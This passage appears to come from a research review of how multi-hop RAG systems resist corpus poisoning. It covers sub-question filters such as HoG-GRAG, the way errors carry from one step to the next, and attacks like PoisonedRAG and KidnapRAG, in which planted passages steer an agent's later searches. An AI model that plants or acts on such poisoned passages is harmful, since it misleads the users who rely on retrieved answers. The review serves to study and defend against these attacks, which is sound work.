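In each set of 300 clean questions, HoG-GRAG flagged 19 to 28 and lost 3 to 7 correct answers. The repair runs only on flagged questions, so it probably turned 16% to 25% of the false alarms into wrong answers. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe the repair as largely conservative and found no significant loss at the 1% level. But all the clean questions started out correct, so the defense could only lower the score. A result as one-sided as 7 answers lost and none gained would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, which many researchers would count as significant.

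HoG-GRAG still raises overall accuracy if successful attacks affect more than about 1.5% to 4% of questions, according to the formula used earlier for AV Filter.

These tests favour the defense because all the questions had only two hops and the sub-questions came from existing annotations. A deployed system would have to write its own sub-questions, and Kumar's results with Qwen show how much that can weaken the check.

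### A false answer in the next sub-question

HoG-GRAG missed 17% to 29% of the poisoned questions. One was which stadium hosted the bowl game that Jeff Tisdel coached Nevada to win. The correct answers are the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl for the first step and Sam Boyd Stadium for the second. The poisoned graph gave the Rose Bowl for the first step, so the second sub-question became where the Rose Bowl was played. The subgraph gave only Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium. HoG-GRAG didn't flag the question because each step had exactly one answer.

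The same error would make a passage filter delete clean evidence. If a planted passage says that another actress played Corliss Archer, the second statement becomes "[the other actress] held a government position". Temple's passage doesn't imply this, so the filter would reject the passage. The entailment model would be right about the statement it received, so a more accurate model would make the same decision.

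The chance of such an error grows with the length of the chain. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, calculate that if an attacker can corrupt each step with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a three-hop chain goes wrong with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 66\%$$

They argue that later steps rarely correct the mistake because each new search gathers evidence about the wrong entity. But their main test stopped each run at the first search for a wrong entity, so it doesn't show how often an agent (a model that chooses its own searches) would have recovered.

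In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) changed one fact in the text an agent had retrieved at a given step, then let it carry out the remaining steps. The agent still answered correctly 71% of the time after a change at the first step, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. It searched again in 301 cases, and the false value appeared in a later search in only 19 of them (6%).

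This suggests that errors carry over less often than we might fear, but the test was milder than a poisoned corpus would be. Pothuru and colleagues changed only the agent's copy of the text, so later searches could still find the true fact. Some false values were also easy to reject, such as "Chris Harrison" in place of East Timor when the next step needed a country. A real attacker would choose a plausible name and leave the false passage in the corpus.

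*Hi-Q* (2026) also argues that early errors rarely reach the final answer, because its system leaves a sub-question unresolved if the corpus can't answer it. This protects against a badly split question but less against poisoning, since the planted passage does supply an answer. In *ConRAG*, filling earlier answers into later steps helped less when those answers were wrong.

Splitting the question offers some protection against poison written for the whole question. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective when a system worked through sub-questions over several turns, and they attribute this to the changed search queries. But an attacker can also target the steps. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents that searched step by step without a filter, and all the attacks they compared used passages written to match the agent's own searches.

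With Llama-3.3-70B on HotpotQA, accuracy was 75% without an attack and 56% under PoisonedRAG. It fell to 20% when the planted passages also steered the agent's next searches. On MuSiQue, the corresponding figures were 38%, 20% and 1%. Across all models and datasets, PoisonedRAG produced its target answer at most 10% of the time, although the target was a harmful response that some models may have refused to give. These results show that follow-up searches are a serious weakness, but they don't measure what a sub-question filter would have deleted.

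None of these experiments measured how many clean passages such a filter removes after a poisoned first step. The closest figure is Kumar's 0.546 for questions whose top passage wasn't a supporting one. The check was close to random on those questions, but no attacker had chosen the wrong passage. A planted name could make the correct answer passage rank below the distractors, particularly if the distractors mention that name.

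A filter would be less likely to remove clean evidence if it kept every plausible answer to the first sub-question and ran the second step for each. If it kept both actresses, Temple's passage would match one version of the second sub-question. But the filter would also let more poisoned passages through, and the number of versions could double at every further step.

### Searching again and the extra model calls

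A filled-in sub-question can also serve as a new search query, which may recover a supporting passage that the retriever missed or a filter deleted. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this on 48 invented cases in which the first passages supported a false answer and the decisive record was elsewhere in the corpus. The system adds newly found information to its second query. It was compared with the same model writing ordinary search queries, and each was allowed two searches.

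Both versions solved all 24 one-hop cases. On the 24 two-hop cases, Socrates-RAG solved 21 and the version with ordinary queries solved 14. RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which can't search again, solved none of the 48. But the cases all followed a few templates, and the planted pages supported a false final answer rather than a false link between the steps. The test therefore shows the value of filling in a correct first answer, but it doesn't show what happens when that answer is poisoned.

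Both versions in this test averaged three model calls per question, but Socrates-RAG generated 84% more text and took about 25 seconds per question instead of 16. HoG-GRAG added an average of 3.1 to 4.0 calls per question on two-hop chains, and longer chains would need more.

Checking ten passages against two sub-questions also takes 20 runs of an entailment model instead of ten, though these models are much smaller than most generators. Kumar points out that two methods, Self-Ask and IRCoT, already break questions into steps to guide their searches. A system built on either would already have its sub-questions, so the added computation would be mainly the extra entailment runs.
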